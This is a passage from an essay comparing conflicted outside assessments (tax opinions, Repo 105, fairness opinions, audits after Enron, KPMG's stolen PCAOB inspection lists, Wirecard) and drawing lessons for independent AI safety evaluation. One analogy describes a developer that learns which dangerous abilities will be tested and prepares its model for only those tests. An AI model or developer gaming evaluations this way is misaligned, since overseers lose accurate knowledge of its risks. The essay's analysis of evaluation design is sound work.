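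On either reading, a client that chooses a conflicted adviser risks losing its own protection from penalties. This is unusual, because whoever commissions an assessment normally gains from a lenient assessor while others bear the risk. After *Canal*, a company that wants this protection has a selfish reason to find an adviser with no stake in the deal.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

A legal opinion can also support a misleading result even when its author has made no error. Before its collapse in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a device called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller. In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards, so the deal is in effect a loan. In Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and recorded the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts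 just before a quarter ended, published a smaller balance sheet, and then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

Valukas (2010), the court-appointed examiner, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that Lehman had temporarily removed $38.6 billion from its net balance sheet in this way at the end of 2007, and about $50 billion two quarters later.

To count the deals as sales, Lehman needed a lawyer's opinion that it had legally transferred the securities. No US law firm would give one under US law, so Lehman shopped for one in another legal system. The London firm Linklaters gave one under English law, and Lehman then moved securities from its American companies to its London company so the deals could take place there. The American firms' refusals did not affect the published accounts, because Lehman never disclosed the practice.

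Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006) is a careful letter with clear limits. Linklaters examined only the standard contract, and assumed that the securities were easy to trade, that no foreign law affected the answer and that the contract was not a sham. It argued mainly that the seller kept no property right in the securities, because the buyer could do as it liked with them and only had to return equivalent ones. The letter did not mention American accounting rules. The ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* noted that nobody had suggested Linklaters acted in conflict with UK law.

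Lehman used a narrow answer to support a much broader impression. Martin Kelly, formerly its global financial controller, told Valukas that the only purpose of the deals was to reduce the balance sheet. Edward Grieb, who had held the same job, knew that no American opinion was available and that American securities were going to London. He said this had never concerned him because "I never linked the issues in my head". Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support a claim that Lehman had misled investors by concealing the practice, though he did not decide whether the accounting was technically correct.

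### Closing opinions and the right to sue

Linklaters addressed its letter to Lehman's London company and accepted no liability to anyone else, although it let Lehman show the letter to its auditors. Investors misled by the balance sheet had never seen the letter and were not entitled to rely on it.

A closing opinion, by contrast, goes to the other side in a deal. When a company changes hands, the buyer may insist on a letter from the seller's lawyers confirming, for example, that the seller has authority to sell. The seller still chooses and pays the lawyers, so the conflict of interest remains. But the buyer can lose money if the letter is wrong, and usually has its own lawyers to question the wording.

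When Garelick Farms bought the dairy company West Lynn Creamery in 1998, the sellers stated that no litigation or investigation was pending or threatened. Quimbee's *Dean Foods Co. v. Pappathanasi* recounts that the deal required a letter from the sellers' lawyers. The law firm Rubin and Rudman provided the letter, although lawyers there knew of a federal investigation involving the company. In that case, decided in 2004, a Massachusetts court held the firm liable to the buyer for negligent misrepresentation, even though the buyer had never been its client. The buyer did not have to prove that anyone had lied.

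The recipients' right to sue cannot alone explain why closing opinions are more reliable, because buyers of tax shelters could sue too and still received dishonest opinions. Over a dozen buyers had sued KPMG by the time of the Senate subcommittee's report, and civil suits helped to bring down Jenkens.

A better explanation is that the buyer of a company wants to hear about a problem before paying, whereas the shelter buyer wanted a favourable answer and had no complaint until the IRS challenged the scheme. The US Treasury stood to lose from a wrong opinion, but it did not receive the letter and had to discover the shelter before it could act. A right to sue probably does the most good when it belongs to someone who would be harmed by undeserved approval and who sees the opinion in time to question it. This suggests addressing an AI model's safety assessment to customers or a regulator as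 well as to the developer.

The comparison is loose, however, because closing opinions tend to cover narrower questions than shelter opinions, lawyers have well-settled customs for answering those questions, and the lawyers' fees are not usually a percentage of a tax loss. Any of these differences could make closing opinions more accurate. Finding few lawsuits over them would not prove that they are, because people don't sue over errors that are never discovered.

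### Changing what an opinion can do

The Senate subcommittee's staff wanted to bar a shelter's promoter from collaborating with the firm that wrote the supposedly independent opinion. In 2004 Congress changed the rules for transactions that taxpayers must report to the IRS as potential shelters. Taxpayers could no longer rely on an opinion to avoid penalties if the adviser who wrote it had helped to organise or sell the deal, was paid by the promoter, or charged a fee that depended on the tax benefits being upheld.

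In 2005 the Treasury tried to improve the letters by adding detailed rules on shelter opinions to Circular 230, its code of conduct for tax advisers. An adviser giving such an opinion could no longer assume that a deal had a business purpose or might make a profit before tax, as the BLIPS letters had done. The adviser also had to consider all the relevant facts and disclose any fee or referral arrangement with the promoter.

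But the rules covered so much advice that they became a nuisance. Much of this advice was exempt if it carried a prominent notice that the client could not use it to avoid penalties, so lawyers and accountants began putting the notice at the bottom of nearly every email, including those that had nothing to do with tax. The Treasury withdrew the rules in 2014, conceding that they imposed a burden without necessarily improving the advice. It replaced them with a general duty to use reasonable assumptions and make reasonable efforts to find the facts. This simplification was sensible, but it relied more on advisers' judgment, even though poor judgment by advisers had been the original problem.

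Congress had gone further in 2010. Under a law passed that year, a taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, and no opinion letter can excuse them. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. The law doesn't remove the adviser's conflict of interest, but it gives clients less reason to want a lenient opinion. A letter that can't protect the client is useful mainly as a forecast, so the client has reason to pay for an accurate one. Giving AI developers legal protection for passing an outside check would have the opposite effect, because they would have more reason to want a lenient check.

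The drawback is that the law also penalises people who took honest, independent advice that turned out to be wrong. The rule in *Canal* is more lenient because it still protects clients who choose an adviser without a conflict of interest, but it requires courts to examine each adviser's relationship with the client after the event.

It is hard to tell how much the 2010 law achieved, because the earlier prosecutions, the 2004 law and tougher disclosure rules could have contributed to any decline in the old shelters. From 2011 to 2022, IRS examiners also needed a senior official's approval to impose the new penalty.

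A later scheme gives some reason for doubt. In the 2010s promoters sold investors shares in land, obtained appraisals that valued it at several times its recent price, and had the owners give up the right to develop it in return for charitable deductions. In 2006 Congress had removed the reasonable-cause defence for gross overvaluations of donated property, but the scheme flourished. Some investors presumably thought the IRS would never audit them, and others may have believed the appraisals.

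## Fairness opinions in company mergers

A fairness opinion is a short letter in which an investment bank tells a company's directors that the price in a proposed deal is "fair, from a financial point of view". The directors commission the letter, and shareholders usually see it before they vote on the merger. "Fair" means only that the price falls within a reasonable range. The bank gives no view on whether the company could have got a better price, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission explained in an order in the Federal Register (2007).

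The law almost never requires such letters, but they became customary after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), according to the Journal of Accountancy. In that case the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had agreed to sell the company without properly informing themselves about its value. *Fairness Opinions* (Bebchuk and Kahan, 1989) notes that the court emphasised the directors' failure to obtain a fairness opinion. *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003* (Bowers and Latham, 2004) explains that US courts normally defer to directors who made an informed decision, and that an opinion helps directors show they did. Like a tax opinion, the letter can therefore protect the people who commissioned it even if it is wrong and the shareholders lose money because the price was too low.

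### How wide a "fair" range can be

A "fair" price could mean what the company is worth if it stays independent, what it would fetch in an auction, or what hard bargaining with this buyer would produce. Bebchuk and Kahan found that banks generally did not disclose which meaning they used. Banks also applied a tougher test to bids that managers opposed. In a friendly merger, the price only had to be one that a reasonable board could accept, but a hostile bid was "inadequate" if better terms were available. A bank could therefore call the same $50 a share fair or inadequate, depending on whether managers supported the bid.

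Even if everyone agreed on the meaning, the bank would still have to estimate the value. A common method is discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash a company should produce in future and marks down later years, because later money is worth less and may never arrive. The yearly markdown is the discount rate. If the cash grows at a steady rate forever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

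The table applies it to an imaginary company that will produce $100 million next year, scaled up from an example by Bebchuk and Kahan.

| Discount rate | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1.67 billion | $2.00 billion | $2.50 billion |
| 9% | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 10% | $1.25 billion | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |

An analyst could defend any of these nine figures, and the highest is twice the lowest. A bank that wants to support a sale at $1.3 billion can choose 10% and 2%, and one that wants to resist a hostile bid of $2.2 billion can choose 8% and 4%. Small changes in the two rates have a large effect because the formula divides by the gap between them. The gap is six percentage points in the middle of the table, so moving either rate by one point changes the value by 14% to 20%.

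Real valuations can differ just as widely. In one Delaware case that Bebchuk and Kahan cite, experts' valuations of the same shares ranged from $52 to $122. The growth forecasts often come from the company's managers, and banks generally do not verify them, so a fairness opinion, like a tax opinion, can rest on a false premise.

In March 2008 J.P. Morgan agreed to buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share, and eight days later it raised its offer to $10. One bank issued opinions that both prices were fair, which *How Fair are Fairness Opinions?* (2008) treats as a contradiction. Both opinions could be right, because "fair" sets only a minimum price for a seller. But a shareholder who accepted $2 because of the first opinion would have given up four-fifths of what J.P. Morgan was soon willing to pay.

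### Fees that depend on the deal closing

The bank that writes the opinion has often also advised on the deal, and much of its pay may be a contingent fee, which it receives only if the deal goes ahead. When two Ohio electricity companies merged in the 1980s, Morgan Stanley stood to receive $3.794 million if the merger closed and $350,000 if it did not. Morgan Stanley would have risked losing more than 90% of the larger sum if it had found the terms unfair.

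Some bankers reply that a fee set as a percentage of the sale price gives the seller's bank a reason to hold out for a higher price. Bebchuk and Kahan tested this argument with a fee of 0.1%, which earns the bank $100,000 on a $100 million sale. Pushing the price up to $110 million would earn it another $10,000 but puts the whole fee at risk, so it is worth trying only if the chance of killing the deal is below about 9%. The bank could also lose future clients, because managers would soon hear that it had ruined a sale by asking for too much.

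A bank paid a fixed fee has no direct reward for closing the deal, but it may still hope for future business. Bebchuk and Kahan therefore expected banks to favour managers under either kind of fee, though more strongly when the fee depended on the deal closing. They also doubted that reputation would keep banks honest, because courts paid little attention to the quality of a particular bank's past opinions. For example, when the managers of the food company Stokely-Van Camp proposed to buy it, the bank Dillon Read advised that $55 a share was fair. Quaker Oats then bought the company for $77 a share, 40% more. Even so, a federal appeals court later gave weight to a Dillon Read opinion in another case.

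### What studies of real opinions found

*Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) studied deals from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of the companies being bought (the targets) and 37% of the buyers obtained an opinion. A target's opinion did not affect the deal's outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and the premium was lower still if several advisers gave opinions. This fits the view that opinions discipline boards. However, when the deals were announced, the return on the buyer's shares was 2.3% lower if the buyer had an opinion, especially if it was paying a high premium.

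Investors may have seen the fairness opinion as a sign that the directors wanted legal cover. But boards may be more likely to buy opinions for deals they already doubt, so the opinions did not necessarily make deals worse. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for this selection in deals from 1996 to 2011 and found that opinions did not harm shareholders' wealth. The same problem affects a study of 1,927 deals by Makhija and Narayanan, who found an average premium of 48% with an opinion and 54% without, according to The Middle Market. Banks may have approved low prices, or boards with a low price may have been more eager to get an opinion.

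*Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, by Cain and Denis, examined the valuations in fairness opinions for mergers between 1998 and 2005. A university press release, *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), puts the sample at more than 500 valuations. A bank that wants a deal to close has an incentive to overvalue the target when it works for the buyer, so that the price looks low, and to undervalue it when it works for the target. The dissertation behind the study, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, found this bias only among buyers' banks, which valued targets well above the offer price, while targets' banks were accurate on average.

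Top-tier banks' valuations were more accurate, which is some evidence for the value of reputation, although a bank's ranking made no difference to how optimistic buyers' banks were. Neither accuracy nor optimism was related to whether the fee was contingent. Share prices reacted to the gap between the valuations and the offer price, so the valuations gave investors new information.

The offer price is a poor benchmark for valuations by a target's bank, however, because a bank that worked backwards from the agreed price would look perfectly accurate. Buyers' banks may also have had an innocent reason for their high valuations, if they counted savings that only the buyer could make by combining the two companies.

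Calomiris and Hitscherich (2007) examined the fees that targets paid their banks in cash tender offers, where the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. If contingent fees made banks accept low prices, targets should have received higher premiums when more of the bank's fee was fixed, but they did not. The study also found no evidence that a buyer could win over the target's bank through an earlier banking relationship. Fees tended to be larger when more of the fee was contingent, as we would expect if banks charge extra for the risk of not being paid.

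These results are reassuring about contingent fees, but less so about banks' independence in general. If the hope of future business also biases banks on fixed fees, comparing them with banks on contingent fees will not reveal the bias they share. The companies also chose their own banks and fees, so selection may have affected the results.

*Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Shaffer, 2019) studies discounted cash flow valuations from 2006 to 2016. It estimates the discount rate each bank should have used according to financial theory and industry practice, so it doesn't rely on the deal price as the measure of true value. If banks were working backwards from the deal price, they would use higher discount rates when the price was low, to make the company look less valuable.

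When the agreed premium was five percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate about 0.1 percentage points higher than it should have been. In a typical valuation, this lowers the implied premium by about 1.5 percentage points, or about 30% of the five-point difference. This estimate excludes any changes banks may have made to their forecasts.

Shaffer also found good evidence that the valuations are informative. In a small group of deals that collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, targets with higher fairness valuations later had better share returns. This held even after he accounted for the premium that shareholders lost. A fairness opinion thus seems to contain information that the market price does not, but its valuation seems biased towards the agreed price.

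### Disclosure under Rule 5150

In 2007 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, adopted what is now Rule 5150, *Fairness Opinions*. It applies when a bank has reason to know that public shareholders will see or hear about its opinion. The bank must disclose whether it will receive a contingent fee and any material paid relationship with either side that existed in the past two years or is planned. It must also say whether it verified the information its client gave it, whether an internal fairness committee approved the opinion, and whether the opinion covers the fairness of what the company's managers will receive.

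One commenter wanted banks to disclose the size of the contingent fee, but FINRA thought it enough for shareholders to know that one existed. The size is important because a bank with 10% of its pay depending on the deal has much less reason to favour it than a bank with 90%. The rule also does not require the bank to verify anything, and a bank that has checked none of the client's figures only has to say so in a blanket statement.

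The fairness committee is more promising because it must include people who are not working on the deal and who have less to lose personally if it fails. But the bank can decide which deals go to a committee, and Bebchuk and Kahan argue that internal procedures mostly protect the interests of the bank, which wants the fee and the client as much as the deal team does.

No study appears to show that the rule made opinions more accurate. Cain and Denis studied only valuations from before the rule, and experiments on disclosure suggest that people discount conflicted advice too little even when they know about the conflict. FINRA last amended the rule in December 2008. FINRA (2026) proposes changing its rules on underwriting terms and private placements, but not Rule 5150.

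### A second bank on a fixed fee

Bebchuk and Kahan suggested that a company could keep its main bank on a contingent fee and hire a second bank to write the opinion. The second bank should have no other role in the deal and no long-standing relationship with the company. They cautioned that this bank would still want more work from managers, especially if it specialised in fairness opinions, and that managers could still shop for a favourable opinion.

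The sale of Del Monte Foods shows that an adviser can also hide facts from the board it advises. Barclays was advising Del Monte but also wanted to lend money to the buyers. In September 2010 it brought the private equity firm KKR together with Vestar, the highest bidder in an earlier round, although both firms had promised not to team up without Del Monte's permission. Barclays and KKR then hid Vestar's involvement from the board, as Vice Chancellor Laster (2011) found in *In re Del Monte Foods Company Shareholders Litigation*. That November a group led by KKR agreed to buy the company for $5.3 billion, or $19 a share.

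Barclays received $2.5 million for its fairness opinion on the sale of Del Monte. If the deal closed, it stood to earn another $21 million, plus $21–24 million for its part in the lending. These additional fees came to at least $42 million, about 17 times what it earned for the opinion. When Del Monte's board let Barclays join the lending, Barclays said that the company needed a second opinion from an independent firm. Del Monte hired Perella Weinberg for $3 million, payable whether or not the deal closed. This was less than 0.1% of the sale price, so expense is a weak argument against a second opinion in a deal of that size.

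Perella Weinberg also found $19 a share fair, and it may well have been right. It looked for a better bid after the court intervened, but none emerged, according to Insurance Journal's *Del Monte, Barclays to Pay $89.4M to Settle Investors' Suit* (2011). The main problem was how Barclays had run the sale. Even if real competition between KKR and Vestar would have produced $20 a share, $19 could still have been within the fair range. A second opinion on the same narrow question does not check how the first adviser behaved. An AI developer would have the same problem if the first evaluator had chosen easy tests and a second was hired only to review the results.

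No study seems to have measured whether second banks on fixed fees give more accurate opinions. The closest evidence comes from Kisgen and colleagues, who found lower premiums with several advisers, but their result concerns buyers and doesn't directly measure accuracy. Cain and Denis found that accuracy was unrelated to contingent fees, which is a reason not to expect much from changing the fee alone.

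### Court scrutiny and liability

Laster delayed the Del Monte shareholder vote for 20 days and suspended terms that discouraged other bids. The new owners and Barclays later funded an $89.4 million settlement with shareholders, according to *Del Monte Settlement Highlights Risk of Conflicts in Buyout Financing* (2011). The deal would have looked mostly normal without the lawsuit, which let shareholders' lawyers read internal documents and question the bankers under oath. The directors themselves had learned about much of Barclays' conduct only from that evidence.

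The bank RBC Capital Markets lost at trial over its role in the 2011 sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. RBC was Rural/Metro's main adviser, and it timed the sale to coincide with the auction of a rival ambulance business, hoping that bidders for the rival would hire it to arrange their loans. Justice Valihura (2015) recounts in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* that RBC hoped to earn up to $60.1 million from the two deals. Up to $55 million of this would come from financing, more than ten times its advisory fee.

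The timing suited RBC better than its client, because several large bidders were busy with the other auction. J.P. Morgan had advised Rural/Metro's chief executive to wait and carry out the company's growth plan. He shared this advice only with the director leading the sale and with RBC's lead banker, whose own advice it contradicted. RBC's presentations to the directors in February and March 2011 contained no valuation figures. When the directors on the sale committee doubted Warburg's offer, RBC lowered its valuation of the company, according to Quimbee's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*. Moelis, a second adviser on the sale, settled with shareholders for $5 million.

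The trial court found that shareholders had lost $91.3 million, the difference between what they received and what the company was worth as a going concern. It ordered RBC to pay 83% of that, or $75.8 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment. According to Mondaq, this was the first time that court had held a financial adviser liable for helping a board breach its duty of care.

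Such behaviour may still be profitable despite the risk of a judgment this size. A bank that is certain of $55 million in extra fees, and risks $75.8 million in damages, gains on average unless its chance of losing in court is above 73%. Damage to its reputation would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. Shareholders also have to prove that the bank knowingly took part in the board's breach, as Micheletti (2016) stresses in *Delaware Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Aiding-and-Abetting Liability for Financial Advisors*. A banker who had sincerely convinced himself that a high discount rate was right would probably not be held liable.

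Carney argues in *Fairness Opinions* that banks should be liable only for fraud, because courts are wrong to treat a company's value as something an expert can determine. He thinks courts and investors should give the opinions little weight. It would be unfair to punish a bank for choosing one of several reasonable figures, but courts can still ask it to disclose the others. Bebchuk and Kahan suggested that courts give more weight to an opinion if the bank defines "fair", gives a range of fair prices and shows how the result changes with the assumptions. If reasonable estimates run from $50 to $90 a share, a bank can call $55 fair, but a published range would show shareholders that the price was near the bottom. An AI evaluator could similarly report how close a model came to a red line and how much that margin depends on testing effort, rather than only that the model passed.

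Another proposal is for a quasi-public body to set standards for these valuations, so that banks have less freedom to choose their methods. Unusual assumptions would then be easier to spot, although forecasting a company's growth would still require judgment.

Court scrutiny is the only one of these fixes with direct evidence of improvement. Shaffer found that banks' tendency to adjust the discount rate to suit the price weakened in the later years of his sample. He thinks this was likely a response to a Delaware ruling, *In re Southern Peru*, that criticised valuations by Goldman Sachs. The timing fits, but he had no comparison group of banks outside the courts' reach, and the Del Monte and RBC cases fell within the same years. Banks may also have started adjusting something harder to check, such as the growth forecast.

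## Auditor independence before and after Enron

Companies that sell shares to the American public must hire an outside accountant to audit their annual accounts. The company pays for the audit, and the investors and lenders who rely on it usually never meet the auditor. Auditors normally hope to be rehired every year, so they risk losing future fees if they displease the company. Until 2002, the managers who prepared the accounts largely decided whether to rehire the auditor.

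Almost every audit ends in a favourable opinion, so investors can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one by reading the opinion. This doesn't prove that auditors are lenient, because a good auditor gets managers to correct the accounts before publishing them.

### The reputation argument

The best-known reason for trusting auditors anyway comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), which defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Independence concerns whether the auditor reports a breach it has discovered.

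An auditor who already knows a company can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer could, so existing clients are especially profitable. A client can use this to pressure its auditor by threatening to leave. But an auditor who gives in may lose other clients if the truth comes out, because investors will stop trusting its audits. The risk of losing the profits from those clients discourages cheating, and a large firm has more of these profits to lose.

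Suppose every client is worth the same future profit, and an auditor will lose one client unless it hides that client's losses. The deception has a 5% chance of being discovered, in which case a fifth of the auditor's other clients leave. An auditor with N other clients can therefore expect to lose 0.05 × 0.2 × N, or N/100, of them by cheating. Cheating keeps one client, so it is profitable only if the auditor has fewer than 100 others.

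*Does Size Matter* (2000) found some support for the argument in a study of auditors' local offices. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning, which is an auditor's statement of serious doubt about whether a company can survive. Auditors who mainly feared losing fees should have been less likely to warn larger clients, because those clients pay more. However, a larger client's collapse also brings bigger lawsuits, and an average across many companies is weak evidence of how an office treats the few clients it most wants to keep.

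### Arthur Andersen and Enron

By this reasoning, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, should have been very hard to corrupt. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. That $52 million was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion.

Enron had been hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In February 2001 senior people at Andersen discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from one partnership. They kept Enron as a client, expecting that its fees could reach $100 million a year and that they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). That November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December.

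If the firm's partners had weighed the decision as DeAngelo describes, they would have protected a client paying $100 million a year only if they put the chance of losing the whole firm below about 1%. They may have believed the chance was that low. But the people doing the audit also had different interests from the firm's. Enron made up a far larger share of the career of David Duncan, the Houston partner in charge, than of the firm's business.

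Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen removed him from Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained. Internal review is supposed to protect the firm from a partner who is too close to a client, but here the client also had influence over the reviewer.

Andersen also audited the results of its own advice. An investigation by Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advising on two groups of the partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. The emails and fees are consistent with deliberate leniency, gradual moral seduction, or both.

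In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then Andersen's reputation was too damaged for it to return as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Andersen lost the deposit that DeAngelo described, but the prospect of losing it had not kept the firm honest. Researchers disagree about how much investors cared about Andersen's reputation. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted to the shredding. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news on the same days could explain much of the fall. Andersen's collapse left only four firms big enough to audit most large companies, which may have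 made prosecutors more reluctant to destroy another, and KPMG, one of the four, survived its admission of tax fraud in 2005.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), Enron's bankruptcy raised several important questions, including whether Andersen's consulting had compromised its independence. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed consulting and several other sources of pressure on auditors.

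| Reform | Main requirement | Source of bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on services | The auditor may not sell the client bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal auditing or certain other services | Checking one's own work; hope of profitable side contracts |
| Audit committee | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers' power to reward or dismiss the auditor |
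| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years | Loyalty to the client and to one's own past decisions |
| Waiting period | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top financial officers worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year | Hope of a job with the client; deference to former colleagues |
| Public inspection | A public board reviews samples of auditors' work | Low chance that anyone will discover a lenient audit |

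The ban on services also covers fairness opinions, so an auditor can't tell a client's shareholders that a merger price is fair and then audit the merged company's accounts. But an auditor can still sell most kinds of tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

Having the audit committee choose the auditor is better than letting managers choose, since the committee's members don't prepare the accounts and may be sued if the accounts are wrong. But they are still directors of the company and may not welcome bad news about it. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* and found that managers often still had a strong influence over which auditors were hired or dismissed.

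Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer at the company Waste Management had worked as an auditor at Andersen, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Andersen approved accounts that overstated the company's profits by more than $1 billion. A one-year waiting period makes such moves slower and less convenient, but friendships between former colleagues can last much longer than that.

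Under all these reforms, the client still pays the auditor. But a levy on public companies and brokers funds the inspectors, and neither the audit firm nor its client decides whether to hire them.

### How the public inspectors work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) annually inspects firms with more than 100 public clients, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to examine without input from the firm. They read the auditor's working papers, interview the staff and send written comments on possible failings, to which the firm can reply. Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious failings, where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

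A Part I.A deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. An auditor who never counted the stock in a warehouse has given an unsupported opinion even if all the stock is there. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* explain that inspectors often can't determine whether the accounts were wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. Inspectors might therefore miss a fraud if the client deceived its auditor with forged documents, since the auditor's papers could look good.

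Investors also learn less than the inspectors do. The published report identifies the companies only as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, so shareholders can't look up whether the inspectors faulted their company's audit. The board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but clients and investors don't know about them in the meantime.

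### The latest deficiency rates

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 public company audits at 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23% of those audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
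| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The deficiency rate across all American audits was probably lower than 23%, though nobody can calculate it from these figures. Inspectors pick some audits at random, but they choose most because the client or its accounting looks risky, and then concentrate on the hardest parts.

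The same problem affects comparisons between years. Suppose 200 of 1,000 audits are risky, and inspectors would fault 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If they examine 80 risky audits and 20 ordinary ones, they will find about 25 deficient audits. If they examine 40 risky ones and 60 ordinary ones the next year, they will find about 15. The published rate falls by ten percentage points even though no auditor has improved.

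The fall in deficiency rates at the Big Four was too large to be luck. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each firm and that EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in one year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer put the odds of EY's improvement arising by chance at 1 in 6,000. His calculation doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them.

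Kramer suspects the regulator has become more lenient. Firms may challenge a draft report before the board publishes it, and he thinks some of the Big Four may have persuaded the new board to remove findings. He points out that the board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, although it dated all four on the same day the year before. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

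The evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. He calls a rate of 8% improbable given the trend since 2022, but *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reported that the Big Four's rate was already 12% in 2020. Many small firms without political influence also improved, which is easier to explain by better audits or generally softer inspections than by favours to the Big Four. The board's chairman said in October 2026 that staff were still trying to identify the causes.

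### KPMG's stolen inspection lists

If a firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose, it can improve its inspection results without improving its other audits. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when, in 2015, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about planned inspections. Over the next two years, senior people at KPMG obtained lists of audits chosen for inspection from others who worked at the board. After KPMG had signed its opinions, they had staff review some of these audits and revise the working papers.

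KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay the SEC $50 million to settle charges that it had altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC also found that some KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, including tests on ethics. Stricter rules about fees or consulting would not have stopped this deliberate cheating, because the audit work was altered to mislead inspectors rather than to help a client.

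The scheme came to light after a KPMG partner reported receiving a tip about a planned inspection. Until then, improved inspection results could have looked like evidence that the reform was working. Similarly, an AI developer that learns which dangerous abilities an evaluator plans to test for could prepare its model for those tests and leave other dangerous abilities unfixed.

### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

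Confirming a bank balance with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. We can't tell from EY's failure to do it whether the firm wanted to please its client or was too trusting. Independence rules would help in the first case but might not in the second. Germany had public oversight of auditors too, and European law already limited how long a firm could audit the same company, but neither exposed the fraud in time. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

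Another commissioned check helped expose the problem. After the newspaper's reports, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate specific allegations. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that important parts of Wirecard's revenue existed, and EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard paid for KPMG's investigation, but KPMG had no past opinion to defend, the questions were narrow, and journalists and investors were waiting for the answers.

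### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The firms that the PCAOB inspects don't fund it, but the board depends on the SEC, which approves its budget and levy every year. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling also lets the SEC remove board members at will.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision, so the board kept its legal powers to inspect and punish auditors. Canadian Accountant reported that the board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC has since replaced most of the other members.

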